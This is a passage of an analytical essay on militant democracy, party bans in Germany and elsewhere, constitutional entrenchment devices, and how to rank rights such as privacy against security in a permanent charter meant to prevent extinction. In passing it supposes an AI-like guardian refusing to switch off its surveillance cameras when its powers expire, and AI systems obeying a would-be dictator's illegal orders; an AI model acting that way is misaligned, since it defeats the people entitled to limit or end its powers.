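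Later critics have focused on who would use these powers. In "What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?" (2017), Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue that no democratic procedure can decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, because that decision determines who may take part in the procedure. They conclude that the decision is arbitrary and that whoever makes it can exclude their rivals. West Germany's experience partly supports them. From 1972 the authorities checked the loyalty of about 3.5 million state employees and job applicants, and rejected about 1,250 of the applicants, most of them on the left. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had violated the rights of Dorothea Vogt, a teacher dismissed for belonging to a legal communist party.

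### The German model

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, protects itself in several ways:

- Article 79(3), often called the "eternity clause", forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the country's division into federal states.
- Article 21 allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that works against the "free democratic basic order" or threatens the survival of the state.
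- Article 18 allows the court to declare that someone has forfeited certain rights, such as freedom of the press or of assembly, by using them to fight that order.

The court has rarely used these powers against people. It has received four applications under Article 18 and granted none. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) counts only two party bans in the court's 75 years. The court banned the Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party, in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956. The KPD had won only 2.2% of the vote in the previous federal election, but the judges held that they could ban a party even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

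The next target was the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). As Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, a 2001 application to ban it failed chiefly because domestic intelligence had informants high up in the party. If the state's agents help to run a party, judges can't tell how much of the evidence against it comes from the state. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, tried again in 2013 after the informants had stopped work.

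In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the judges called a ban the sharpest weapon a democracy has against an organised enemy, but a "double-edged" one. They set out conditions that a party has to meet before they will ban it:

1. It aims to abolish or undermine human dignity, democracy or the rule of law.
2. It works towards that aim actively and systematically. Holding or expressing anti-constitutional views is not enough.
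3. Specific and weighty evidence suggests that it could succeed.

The NPD met the first two conditions because it wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and was working systematically to get one. But the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains that the party had fewer than 6,000 members, no seats in any state parliament or the Bundestag, and no other party willing to form a coalition with it. The judges unanimously refused the ban and left the party's acts of intimidation to the police and the criminal courts. They also abandoned the 1956 rule that a party's chance of success did not matter. *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* attributes much of this change to the European Court of Human Rights.

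Article 21 protects fewer principles than the eternity clause does. For example, a party may campaign to abolish the federal states, although no amendment could lawfully do so. German law therefore lets people argue for changes they can never enact, and reserves party bans for threats to a few central principles.

The third condition creates a timing problem. A weak party is too harmless to ban, but once a party is strong enough to ban, banning it would exclude millions of voters. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a nationalist party that won about a fifth of the vote in the 2025 federal election, is well past that point. It is three seats short of a majority in Saxony-Anhalt, according to Kissmann (2026), *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*. The state parliament was due to vote on 8 December 2026 on whether to make Ulrich Siegmund the AfD's first state premier.

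The dispute over the AfD is about its aims and conduct, since nobody doubts that it could succeed. In May 2025 domestic intelligence classified the whole party as definitely right-wing extremist, mainly because of its ethnic idea of the German people. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the agency may not use this classification until the court has decided the main case, which it will hear from March 2027. MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) describes another provisional ruling, in which a higher court let the authorities in Lower Saxony keep their stricter classification of the party's branch there. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that a group of experts studied the AfD's programmes, parliamentary motions and officials' statements and concluded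 that an application for a ban would have good prospects.

Only the federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can apply for a ban on the AfD, and by early December none of them had. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, want to start with the party's branches in four eastern states. Opponents warn that a case could take years and still fail, or could make the party a martyr. In a poll that May, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one. *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* reports that Germany's interior ministers discussed the AfD at their December conference but could not agree on next steps.

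The list of possible applicants also illustrates the critics' point, because an AfD federal government could ask for bans on other parties. The judges would still decide, so the safeguard would depend on who had appointed them.

### The American and European tests

American law protects advocacy much more strongly. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally of taking revenge on the government. The court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

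An earlier American test shows why this matters for a guarantee against extinction. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist leaders. It adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who had asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech. Suppose a pamphlet has a one-in-a-billion chance of inspiring somebody to kill all 8 billion people. The expected loss is eight lives, which many people would think enough to justify a ban. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion chance, so a censor could use the formula against almost any publication. *Brandenburg* avoids this problem because, under its test, a remote chance of harm never justifies punishment, however terrible the harm.

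The European Court of Human Rights takes a middle position. Its main case concerns Refah, an Islamist party that won the most seats in Turkey's 1995 election and led a coalition government. Turkey's constitutional court dissolved Refah in 1998, partly because its leaders had proposed separate legal systems for different religions and had left open the use of force. In 2003 the European judges unanimously upheld the ban. They held that a party may campaign to change even the constitution if its methods are lawful and democratic and the change is compatible with democracy. A state may act before a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans, but it needs plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent danger.

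| Case | What the state may restrict | How near the danger has to be |
|---|---|---|
| KPD (Germany, 1956) | A party determined to fight the democratic order | No prospect of success needed |
| NPD (Germany, 2017) | A party systematically working against that order | Success at least possible |
| Refah (European Court, 2003) | A party whose plans are incompatible with democracy | Sufficiently imminent |
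| *Brandenburg* (United States, 1969) | Speech that aims to incite lawbreaking | Imminent and likely |

Some politicians from the banned Refah party, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a new party in 2001, won the next election, and were still governing more than twenty years later. Supporters of the ban could say that it forced them to moderate their programme. Critics of Erdoğan could say that it only delayed the danger, and that limits on how any government can use its power would have protected Turkey better.

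### Advocacy, planning and acquiring the means

Opponents of a permanent charter may do very different things. Someone might argue that humanity should die out, plan with others to make that happen, or acquire a virus that could cause it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which an American teacher founded in 1991, has urged people for decades to stop having children. It endangers nobody, although it opposes the charter's most basic guarantee.

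Suppose police stop 99% of plots when the plotters try to get the means, so that 1 in 100 gets through. If they also stop 90% of plots at the planning stage, and the two checks are independent, only 1 in 1,000 gets through. Policing advocacy might catch half of the future plotters earlier and reduce this to 1 in 2,000. But police would have to investigate everyone who expressed the opinion, nearly all of whom would never plan anything, and this would chill political discussion in general. Most of the protection comes from stopping people who are planning an attack or acquiring the means.

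Publishing a working recipe for a plague gives readers the means to make one, whatever opinion accompanies it. A guarantee against mass-casualty attacks may therefore have to restrict such recipes, and perhaps some dangerous research, but it need not stop anyone from arguing that the restriction is a mistake. If no lawful procedure can repeal the restriction, campaigning against it cannot release the recipes. If a procedure does exist, the founders presumably wanted people to discuss using it.

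Tyranny is different because persuasion can give a would-be dictator the supporters, votes and offices needed to take power. This is the best argument for militant democracy. But a dictator also has to cancel later elections, control the courts, and command soldiers or AI systems that will obey illegal orders. A society could let a party argue for one-party rule, and even win an election on that promise, while preventing any winner from doing any of those things. This is better than banning the party because nobody has to judge its intentions. It fails if the winner also gains control of the enforcers, which is how elected leaders have usually become dictators. A guardian independent of the government would remove much of the reason for banning parties, but people would then depend on the guardian.

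### What permanence changes

Governments enforce the mistakes in ordinary constitutions imperfectly. German communists founded a new party in 1968, twelve years after the KPD ban, and the authorities tolerated it. Article 146 of the Basic Law also lets the German people replace it by freely adopting a new constitution, although lawyers disagree about whether that constitution could abandon the principles in the eternity clause.

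The United States came close to permanently protecting slavery. In early 1861 Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters offered this permanent guarantee because they hoped to prevent a catastrophe, civil war. A few states ratified it, but the war ended its chances of adoption, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If the states had adopted the Corwin Amendment and a guardian had enforced it perfectly, Congress would have had no lawful way to abolish slavery in the states, even if abolitionists had convinced almost everyone in the country.

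In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that truth doesn't always defeat persecution, but has the advantage that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when circumstances let it escape. If a suppressed truth reappears once a century and has a 10% chance of escaping each time, it has about a 65% chance of escaping within 1,000 years. With perfect enforcement, that chance would be zero, however often people rediscovered the truth.

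Perfect enforcement also makes mistaken guarantees harder to recognize. If nobody may argue that a guarantee is wrong, later generations will hear only the founders' side and may sincerely believe it. This is a strong reason for a permanent floor to protect campaigns against any of its own clauses, including those that nobody can repeal. Such campaigns could still persuade officials to interpret a bad clause narrowly, or persuade the founders of a new settlement not to copy it. But permanence also makes tolerance more dangerous, because a tyranny that won power through it might last as long as the floor would have. Tolerance is therefore a reasonable risk only if other safeguards keep campaigners from seizing control of the enforcement system.

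### Devices that leave room for correction

Between a clause that nobody can change and one that any majority can repeal, there are several ways to make change difficult but possible.

The most familiar way to make a charter hard to amend is to require a supermajority. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block it. The 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. A high threshold protects guarantees from a passing majority, whether the guarantees are good or bad. It doesn't protect them from a group that can manufacture enough voters to meet the threshold.

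Delays work better against panic. Sweden's parliament must approve most constitutional amendments twice, with a general election in between. Suppose one parliament in ten has a majority for some disastrous amendment, and each election result is independent. Requiring two parliaments in a row to agree reduces the chance that any given pair passes it to 1 in 100, and requiring three reduces the chance to 1 in 1,000. Real results would not be independent, since a frightened public may stay frightened for years, or a government may use the interval to silence its critics. A delay is also dangerous when somebody discovers a new weapon and the floor needs a new prohibition within days. Updating a nightwatchman's code would raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

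A reauthorisation clause makes a law or institution lapse unless people renew it. MacAskill recommends such clauses for new institutions that govern advanced AI, and gives Intelsat as an example. According to Forethought, Intelsat's members began negotiating a definitive agreement five years after the interim one and brought it into force four years after that.

Such a clause suits institutions much better than it suits a ban on weapons that could end civilisation. If a ban needs renewing every 19 years, Jefferson's interval, and each renewal has a 99% chance of success, the ban has about a 41% chance of lapsing at least once in 1,000 years. One solution is to make the ban permanent but let the powers used to enforce it expire unless they are renewed. Making a plague would remain a crime even if people chose not to renew the use of surveillance cameras. American experience suggests that legislators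 renew such powers readily but not always. Congress repeatedly extended three surveillance powers connected with the Patriot Act of 2001, then let them expire in March 2020. Somebody must also enforce the expiry date, and a guardian that refused to switch off its cameras would be as hard to remove as Goertzel's AI Nanny.

A ratchet lets people strengthen a guarantee but never weaken it. The European Convention on Human Rights works roughly this way for its members, which may protect a right more than the convention requires but not less. A ratchet is attractive because later generations can add protections the founders overlooked, and nobody can gradually weaken existing ones.

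A ratchet, which lets a guarantee become stricter but never looser, becomes dangerous when guarantees compete. More protection against hidden weapons may mean less privacy, so if both guarantees have ratchets, people cannot relax one to strengthen the other. If only the security guarantee has a ratchet, every overreaction becomes permanent. With a 10% chance per decade of an unnecessary restriction, people would accumulate about ten in 1,000 years and could repeal none of them. A ratchet is safest on limits to the enforcer's own powers, though even these might prevent the enforcer from stopping a new kind of attack.

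These devices can be combined. For example, a quick vote could add an emergency prohibition that expires after a year, and making it permanent could require a supermajority in two successive parliaments. Repealing an old prohibition could require the same slow procedure, while ending a surveillance power could take only a simple majority. This would let a society respond quickly to a new danger without letting one frightened generation set permanent rules for later ones.

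### Who interprets an unamendable text

Every device depends on somebody to decide what the text means, and that role can carry a lot of power. India's constitution contains no unamendable clause, but in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973) the Supreme Court ruled seven to six that Parliament could not use its amending power to destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The judges did not agree on a complete list of what this included. Later rulings have named free elections, secularism, federalism and the courts' power to review laws, among other things.

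In 1975, after a court had annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament, her government passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the election. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down that part of the amendment, though it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1976 Parliament declared that its power to amend the constitution had no limit, and in 1980 the court struck down that declaration too. But judges did not end the emergency rule that Gandhi had imposed in 1975. In its best-known case from that period, the court ruled that people detained by the government could not challenge their detention in court. Emergency rule ended in 1977, when Gandhi called an election and lost.

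The court has also used the doctrine to protect its own power. In 2014 Parliament passed an amendment giving politicians and other outsiders a role in choosing senior judges, and no member voted against it. The next year the court struck it down by four votes to one, holding that judicial independence was part of the basic structure, and senior judges kept control of appointments. The court may have been right that politicians would have abused the new system, but it was ruling on its own power, and no amendment could overrule it.

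In Honduras, judges used interpretation to remove a guarantee rather than add one. In 2012 Congress, under the leadership of Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In 2015 the chamber ruled that the supposedly unamendable ban on presidents serving again violated fundamental rights and no longer applied. This allowed Hernández, by then president, to run again without any change to the ban's text, and he won a second term in 2017.

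Founders could reduce this danger by separating the people who interpret the floor from those who enforce it, and by forbidding interpreters to rule on their own appointment or powers. They could also let elected bodies temporarily overrule an interpretation. Canada's constitution allows this for many rights, but each override expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. An override might be acceptable for a dispute about speech, but not for a decision to release a dangerous pathogen, which could do permanent damage long before the override expired.

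The stored minds that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would be harder to pack than a court, because an institution could keep consulting fresh copies of the same founders. The copies would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If the founders had believed that digital minds couldn't suffer, every fresh copy would start with that belief, and new evidence would help only if the copies were allowed to learn from it. Copies that could learn might reach conclusions the founders would have rejected, and if nobody could overrule them, they could in effect amend the floor.

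## How to rank guarantees: strict priority or proportionality

Whoever interprets a permanent floor, whether judges or stored copies of its founders, will sometimes have to decide which of two conflicting guarantees gives way. The founders could settle this in advance by ranking the guarantees, so that the higher one always wins. Or they could let interpreters weigh the guarantees in each case, as many constitutional courts do. A ranking leaves less for a corrupt or frightened interpreter to decide, an advantage in a document meant to last forever. But a ranking gives strange results when people are unsure how large a danger is.

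### Rights that always come first

Rawls gave the best-known strict ranking in *A Theory of Justice*. His first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, free speech and the vote. His second deals with wealth and opportunity. The first has lexical priority over the second, which means that no gain in wealth or opportunity, however large, justifies any loss of basic liberties. A government may restrict a basic liberty only to protect liberty, so it may not take away people's votes in return for higher wages.

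The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised Rawls's priority of liberty in "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority" (1973). Liberties can conflict, and a rule that puts liberty first doesn't settle which one should take priority. Even the rules of a debate, which stop people from all speaking at once, depend on a judgement about what debate is for. Governments also restrict liberty to prevent pain and other harms that are not losses of liberty. Hart also doubted that every rational person would refuse to give up some political liberty for a large enough material gain. Rawls later replaced "the most extensive" system of liberties with a "fully adequate" one, which partly answers the objection about conflicting liberties.

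That objection is particularly serious for a permanent floor. An attack that kills millions also ends their liberty, so supporters and opponents of the panopticon could both claim to put liberty first.

Nozick's version avoids this problem. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do, rather than as goals to promote, so a police chief may not frame an innocent person even to stop rioters from killing five. In a passage quoted in Waldron's *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), Nozick explains that society consists of separate people, each with only one life, so it cannot accept a sacrifice now for a later benefit as a single person can. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly described rights as trumps that defeat ordinary arguments about the general welfare.

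Neither Nozick nor Dworkin clearly extended the priority of rights to cases involving catastrophes. In a footnote, Nozick declined to say whether side constraints still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". Dworkin accepted that a government might override a right to prevent a catastrophe.

### How the order decides the answer

Suppose a society has to choose between three policies, and that these estimates are correct:

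| Policy | Chance of a civilisation-ending attack per century | People officials monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Panopticon | 0.1% | 8 billion |
| Tracking one rare ingredient | 0.2% | 10,000 |
| No controls | 5% | None |

A society that gives safety lexical priority over privacy has to choose the panopticon, and one that gives privacy lexical priority over safety has to choose no controls. Most people would probably track the ingredient, which provides nearly all the safety and takes privacy from hardly anyone, but neither ranking allows this.

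A lexical ranking also tends to make everything below the first guarantee irrelevant. Privacy could affect the choice between two policies only if they were exactly equally safe, which real policies almost never are. Rawls wrote that such a ranking works only if the higher principles make limited demands that people can actually meet, because otherwise the lower ones never come into play. A guarantee against extinction fails this condition, since a society can never finish reducing the risk the way it can fully meet a demand that everyone have a vote.

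### One chance in a trillion

Some writers want strict priority for avoiding disaster. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses such a ranking to express mathematically the principle that societies should take precautions against severe environmental harm. But under strict priority, no amount of freedom can outweigh any gain in safety. If preventing extinction came first and banning all private conversation would lower the risk by one in a trillion, the ban would be required, even though it would save an average of only 0.008 lives with 8 billion people alive.

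Giving a freedom strict priority is no better. If officials may never search an innocent person's home, they would have to stop searching homes altogether, even to prevent a plague, because no evidence could make them certain that a search is allowed.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who believes in an absolute rule has three options when an act might break it:

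- Accept no risk. The rule then forbids nearly everything, because almost any act has some chance of breaking it.
- Accept any risk short of certainty. The rule then forbids almost nothing, because people are hardly ever certain.
- Set a threshold, and forbid the act only if the risk is higher.

Applying an absolute prohibition only when the chance of violating it exceeds a threshold leads to a paradox, as Jackson and Smith (2006) showed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer can stop him only by shooting him, and doesn't know whether he means to kill them. Suppose that killing an innocent person is absolutely prohibited, but that the rescuer may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5%. This skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, so the rescuer may shoot. Now suppose that a second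 skier, with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, threatens ten other people. The rescuer may shoot either skier, whether or not he shoots the other. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rescuer may not shoot both.

Huemer adds the reverse case for rankings that put producing some good first. Suppose that preventing extinction has priority over everything else, but only when a measure lowers the risk by at least one in a million. Two surveillance laws that each lower the risk by 0.6 in a million would then not justify any loss of privacy. If parliament combines them in one bill, the bill lowers the risk by 1.2 in a million, so the ranking requires parliament to pass it.

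Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly complains that when improbable dangers are ignored, the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If each of 1,000 viruses has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a government could ignore every one of them. If it describes the danger as "some virus or other", the chance is about one in 10,000, so whoever writes the description would decide whether the absolute rule applies.

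### Attempts to rescue the threshold

Huemer rejects the reply that people should add up the risks of everything they do, saying it would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of punishing an innocent person, and each conviction has a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong. After a million convictions, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person is about 99.995%. If each jury counted only its members' past cases, the standard of proof would depend on which juries they had served on before. A permanent floor makes the problem worse, since any risk that officials keep taking will eventually add up to more than any threshold.

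A more promising reply applies the threshold to each person separately. A court system will certainly punish some innocent people, but each innocent person has only a small chance of being punished. The two skiers are different people, so the rescuer may shoot both. Huemer responds with the example of a soldier who can end a war in several ways but may not impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on anyone. He could shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying, so the rule requires him to destroy a city. This example is very damaging if the rule is the whole of morality, but a defender could add a separate limit on total deaths.

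Another escape is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids people to harm the innocent intentionally but may let them cause harm they foresee and do not intend. A pilot may not know whether civilians are near a weapons factory, but he can presumably know whether he is trying to kill them. Huemer points out that the doctrine usually permits intentional harm to people who are not innocent. The pilot therefore still has to decide how sure he must be that his target is guilty, and he faces the same three options as before.

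Huemer resolves the paradox by giving every reason a large but finite weight. If wrongly imprisoning somebody has a weight of 1,000, a 1% chance of doing so has a weight of 10. But this means enough of some other good can outweigh any right.

### Proportionality in three steps

Constitutional courts already weigh rights against other aims, and many of them use a test called proportionality. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, divides it into three steps:

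1. Suitability: the restriction has to help achieve its aim. Germany once required falconers to pass a shooting test before they could get a licence. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this down because shooting has nothing to do with handling a falcon.
2. Necessity: no equally effective measure may interfere less. To stop shoppers from mistaking puffed-rice Easter rabbits for chocolate, the government had banned them. The court held that a label would have worked as well.
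3. Balancing: the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it has to be to satisfy the other.

The panopticon would pass the first step, because it would catch some attackers. It would fail the second if tracking an ingredient worked equally well, but that condition is demanding. In the earlier example, tracking leaves a 0.2% risk and the panopticon 0.1%, so a government could argue that nothing less than the panopticon would achieve its aim. Judges would then have to weigh the extra safety against the lost freedom.

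Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, describes this last step with a "weight formula". Judges first grade how badly each side would suffer if it lost: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. They use the same numbers for each principle's abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from the case. They then grade the reliability of the assumptions on each side as 1 if certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. If *I* stands for interference, *W* for abstract weight and *R* for reliability, the weight of security relative to privacy is

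(*I*ₛ × *W*ₛ × *R*ₛ) / (*I*ₚ × *W*ₚ × *R*ₚ).

Here is how judges might score the panopticon before anyone has invented a weapon that would justify it:

| | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | 4 | 4 |
| Abstract weight | 4 | 2 |
| Reliability | 1/4 | 1 |
| Product | 4 | 8 |

The ratio is 4/8, less than 1, so privacy prevails. Security has the higher abstract weight because it protects lives, but the danger is speculative while the loss of privacy is certain. If scientists showed that such a weapon was plausible, security's reliability would rise to 1/2 and the two sides would tie, in which case Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature. If the danger became certain, the ratio would be 16/8 and the government could install the cameras.

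The philosopher Jürgen Habermas complained that there are no rational standards for this kind of weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy answers that judges have to defend each grade with reasons. The German court, for example, treated health warnings on cigarettes as a light burden on tobacco companies and the danger of smoking as serious. Few people would dispute either grade, but a dispute over the value of privacy would be much harder to settle. German judges also may not reason quite as the formula describes. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* finds that the formula only partly fits the court's decisions, and fits worst where the court strikes down a law.

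### When the stakes are astronomical

Alexy allows only a few grades because he thinks lawyers can't meaningfully distinguish more. His most detailed scale has nine steps, with values up to 256. He uses it to compare life imprisonment, at the top, with the reason for imposing it on someone who dropped a cigar stub in the street, at the bottom.

Suppose that the formula had no upper limit and the score for interference grew with the number of lives at stake. If losing a million lives scores 4, losing a future of 10²⁴ lives scores 4 × 10¹⁸. Suppose also that reliability can be any probability, and that there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the cameras will prevent this loss. Security's product is then

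4 × 10¹⁸ × 4 × 10⁻¹² = 16 million.

The product for privacy is still 8, so security outweighs it by two million to one. Judges using this version would approve almost any restriction that might slightly lower the risk of extinction, just as they would if safety had strict priority.

That calculation undercounts the loss of privacy if the cameras stay forever, because everyone in that enormous future would live with them. Suppose that a life under permanent surveillance is 90% as good as a free one, and that humanity has an 80% chance of survival without cameras. Surveillance that raised this chance to 85% would do more harm than good, because 0.9 × 85% is only 76.5%. It would have to raise the chance to about 89% to break even. The size of the future makes no difference, since it multiplies the value of both options equally.

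The astronomical argument is much stronger for a temporary sacrifice than for a permanent one. If a century of cameras made civilisation permanently safer, a few generations would live under them and all later ones would benefit. A government that wanted to install cameras would therefore have a reason to call them temporary, whether or not it expected to remove them.

### The hijacked plane

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether saving a larger number of people can ever justify killing innocent people. A law of January 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers were about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Parliament was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in 2003, when a confused man circled Frankfurt in a stolen plane and threatened to crash into the European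 Central Bank.

The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) that the state may not shoot down a plane with innocent people on board, because this would violate the passengers' human dignity by treating them as mere objects for saving others. The judges said the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains, rejecting the argument from the government's supporters that the passengers would die in a few minutes anyway. They also called it an unrealistic fiction to suppose that people who board a plane consent to the air force killing them.

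The judges based this conclusion partly on uncertainty. An association of pilots told the court that a fighter crew can learn very little about what is happening inside another aircraft, so a minister would often be acting on a guess. The judges also refused to weigh the passengers' lives against the lives of people on the ground, even though the state has a duty to protect those people too.

The judges reasoned differently about a plane that carried only attackers. They applied the proportionality test and found that shooting it down could be suitable, necessary and not excessive, partly because the attackers could save themselves at any time by turning back. They still struck down the whole provision because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons for this purpose.

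The judgment therefore combines an absolute rule with balancing. The judges did not decide whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying society itself, because the law covered only lesser attacks. A guarantee against extinction deals with the case they left undecided.

Alexy (2015), in *Human Dignity and Proportionality Analysis*, thinks judges should weigh even dignity against competing principles. He answers the worry that this would make dignity worthless by counting combinations of grades. He grades each side on four factors, because he treats the reliability of factual and moral assumptions as separate factors. Each factor has three possible grades, so each side has 81 possible combinations. If dignity has the top grade on every factor, the other side can justify interfering with it only if it also has the top grade on every factor,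 which happens in one combination out of 81. This shows that dignity would be hard to override, but not how often a government would claim that the exception applies.

### When an emergency never ends

Human rights treaties let governments temporarily suspend many rights. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows this during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The suspension may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion.

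Some rights remain in force even then, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. But present law allows governments to suspend most of the freedoms on a permanent floor, including privacy, free expression and the right to leave a country.

Emergency powers are based on the assumption that normal life will return. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that a suspension of rights must be exceptional and temporary. But if anyone can make a plague at home, the danger lasts as long as people remember how. Suppose it creates a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. Judges who ask whether this year is exceptional will never let the government suspend a right, even though a catastrophe within 1,000 years is more likely than not. If they ask instead whether the danger is grave enough, they will allow a suspension that never ends.

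Real emergencies already tend towards the second outcome. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 and was still renewing it more than seventy years later. After September 2001 the United Kingdom suspended part of the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Proportionality did more to protect these detainees than the definition of an emergency. Britain's highest court accepted in 2004 that there was an emergency, but ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009, and noted that it had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary.

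The founders of a permanent floor would do better to treat a permanent danger as the normal situation. They would then have to decide which restrictions people could live with indefinitely, instead of approving harsh ones because they expected to lift them soon.

### Waldron against the image of a balance

After the September 2001 attacks, many people said that society had to strike a new balance between liberty and security. Waldron examines this idea in a 2003 essay reprinted in *Civil Rights and Security* (2017). He first shows that a greater danger does not automatically justify less liberty. People who have set a maximum risk they will accept must give up some liberty when the danger grows, but people who have set a minimum level of liberty must accept more risk, and politicians should ask them to be braver.

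He then makes four objections to talk of a balance:

- Rights are supposed to resist arguments from consequences, so a change in the consequences may not be a good enough reason to reduce them.
- The people who lose liberty may not be those who gain security.
- A stronger state may protect people from terrorists but leave them less secure against the state.
- Governments often don't know whether a restriction will reduce the danger, and may adopt it because people want revenge or the comfort of seeing something done.

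Waldron develops the second objection in his later book. A seat belt law costs each driver a little freedom and makes the same driver safer. Removing Muslim passengers from a flight because another traveller saw them praying is different, because they lose freedom for the sake of other people's safety. Waldron also describes how measures meant to make Londoners safer led to the death of Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician whom police mistook for a terrorist and shot in 2005.

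The panopticon, unlike the seat belt, would affect people unequally. Everyone would wear a camera and be safer from attack, but the false alarms would fall mostly on people with unusual jobs or habits, and the officials who watched the recordings would gain power over everyone else. Waldron's third objection is the most important for a permanent floor, because protection from tyranny is itself one of the guarantees. A judge who weighs security against privacy as if they were separate overlooks the security that privacy provides.

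Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights. His objections are better read as a list of drawbacks that governments tend to forget than as proof that judges should never weigh rights.

### Rights that give way at a threshold

Threshold deontology is the view that people must respect a right until the harm from respecting it is large enough. For example, the state might be forbidden to kill an innocent person to save ten people but allowed to do it to save a million. This matches how many people think about such cases and is close to what Dworkin said about catastrophes.

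Critics object that any exact threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a million lives, the state may not kill an innocent person to save 999,999 people but may do so to save a million. Ordinary law also has many arbitrary lines, such as voting ages, but they can be moved if they turn out badly. The founders of an unamendable floor would have to choose the right number the first time.

They would also have to say how the threshold applies to risk. If a million expected deaths justify overriding privacy, and only the 8 billion people now alive count, a measure would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least one in 8,000. A one-in-a-trillion reduction would be far too small. But if the founders counted 10²⁴ future lives, the same reduction would save a trillion lives on average, so even tiny reductions in risk would justify overriding privacy.

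### Limits on how much anything can count

A cap on how much any one consideration may count would prevent this. Suppose that losing *n* lives scores

100 × *n* / (*n* + 1 billion).

Losing a billion lives scores 50, losing 8 billion scores about 89, and no loss can score more than 100. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing the whole future then scores at most one ten-billionth, which any serious loss of privacy would outweigh. Alexy's scale has a similar effect because it has a top grade.

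The drawback is that very large differences nearly disappear. A 1% chance of losing 10²⁴ lives scores 1, about the same as certainly losing 10 million. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones will find this absurd. It may still be a reasonable rule for officials, because nobody can check a claim about 10²⁴ lives, and a government that wanted more power could always justify it by imagining a larger future. A cap should also apply to freedoms. Otherwise mild annoyance at laboratory inspections, added up over enough people, could outweigh a real danger of a pandemic.

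### A few absolute rules

Judges could instead enforce a short list of absolute prohibitions and balance everything else. The court did this with the hijacked plane, and Waldron defends such a rule for torture. He notes that lawmakers made some rights absolute because frightened or angry people are tempted to abandon them.

In a 1973 case about secret tape recordings, Germany's constitutional court similarly recognised a core of private life that no public interest, however strong, can justify invading. It confirmed this about thirty years later in a ruling on police microphones in people's homes. Alexy thinks the court is inconsistent, because in other cases it weighs dignity while claiming not to. In 1978, for instance, it let the police cut a suspect's hair and beard by force so that witnesses could recognise him, partly because the interference was fairly minor.

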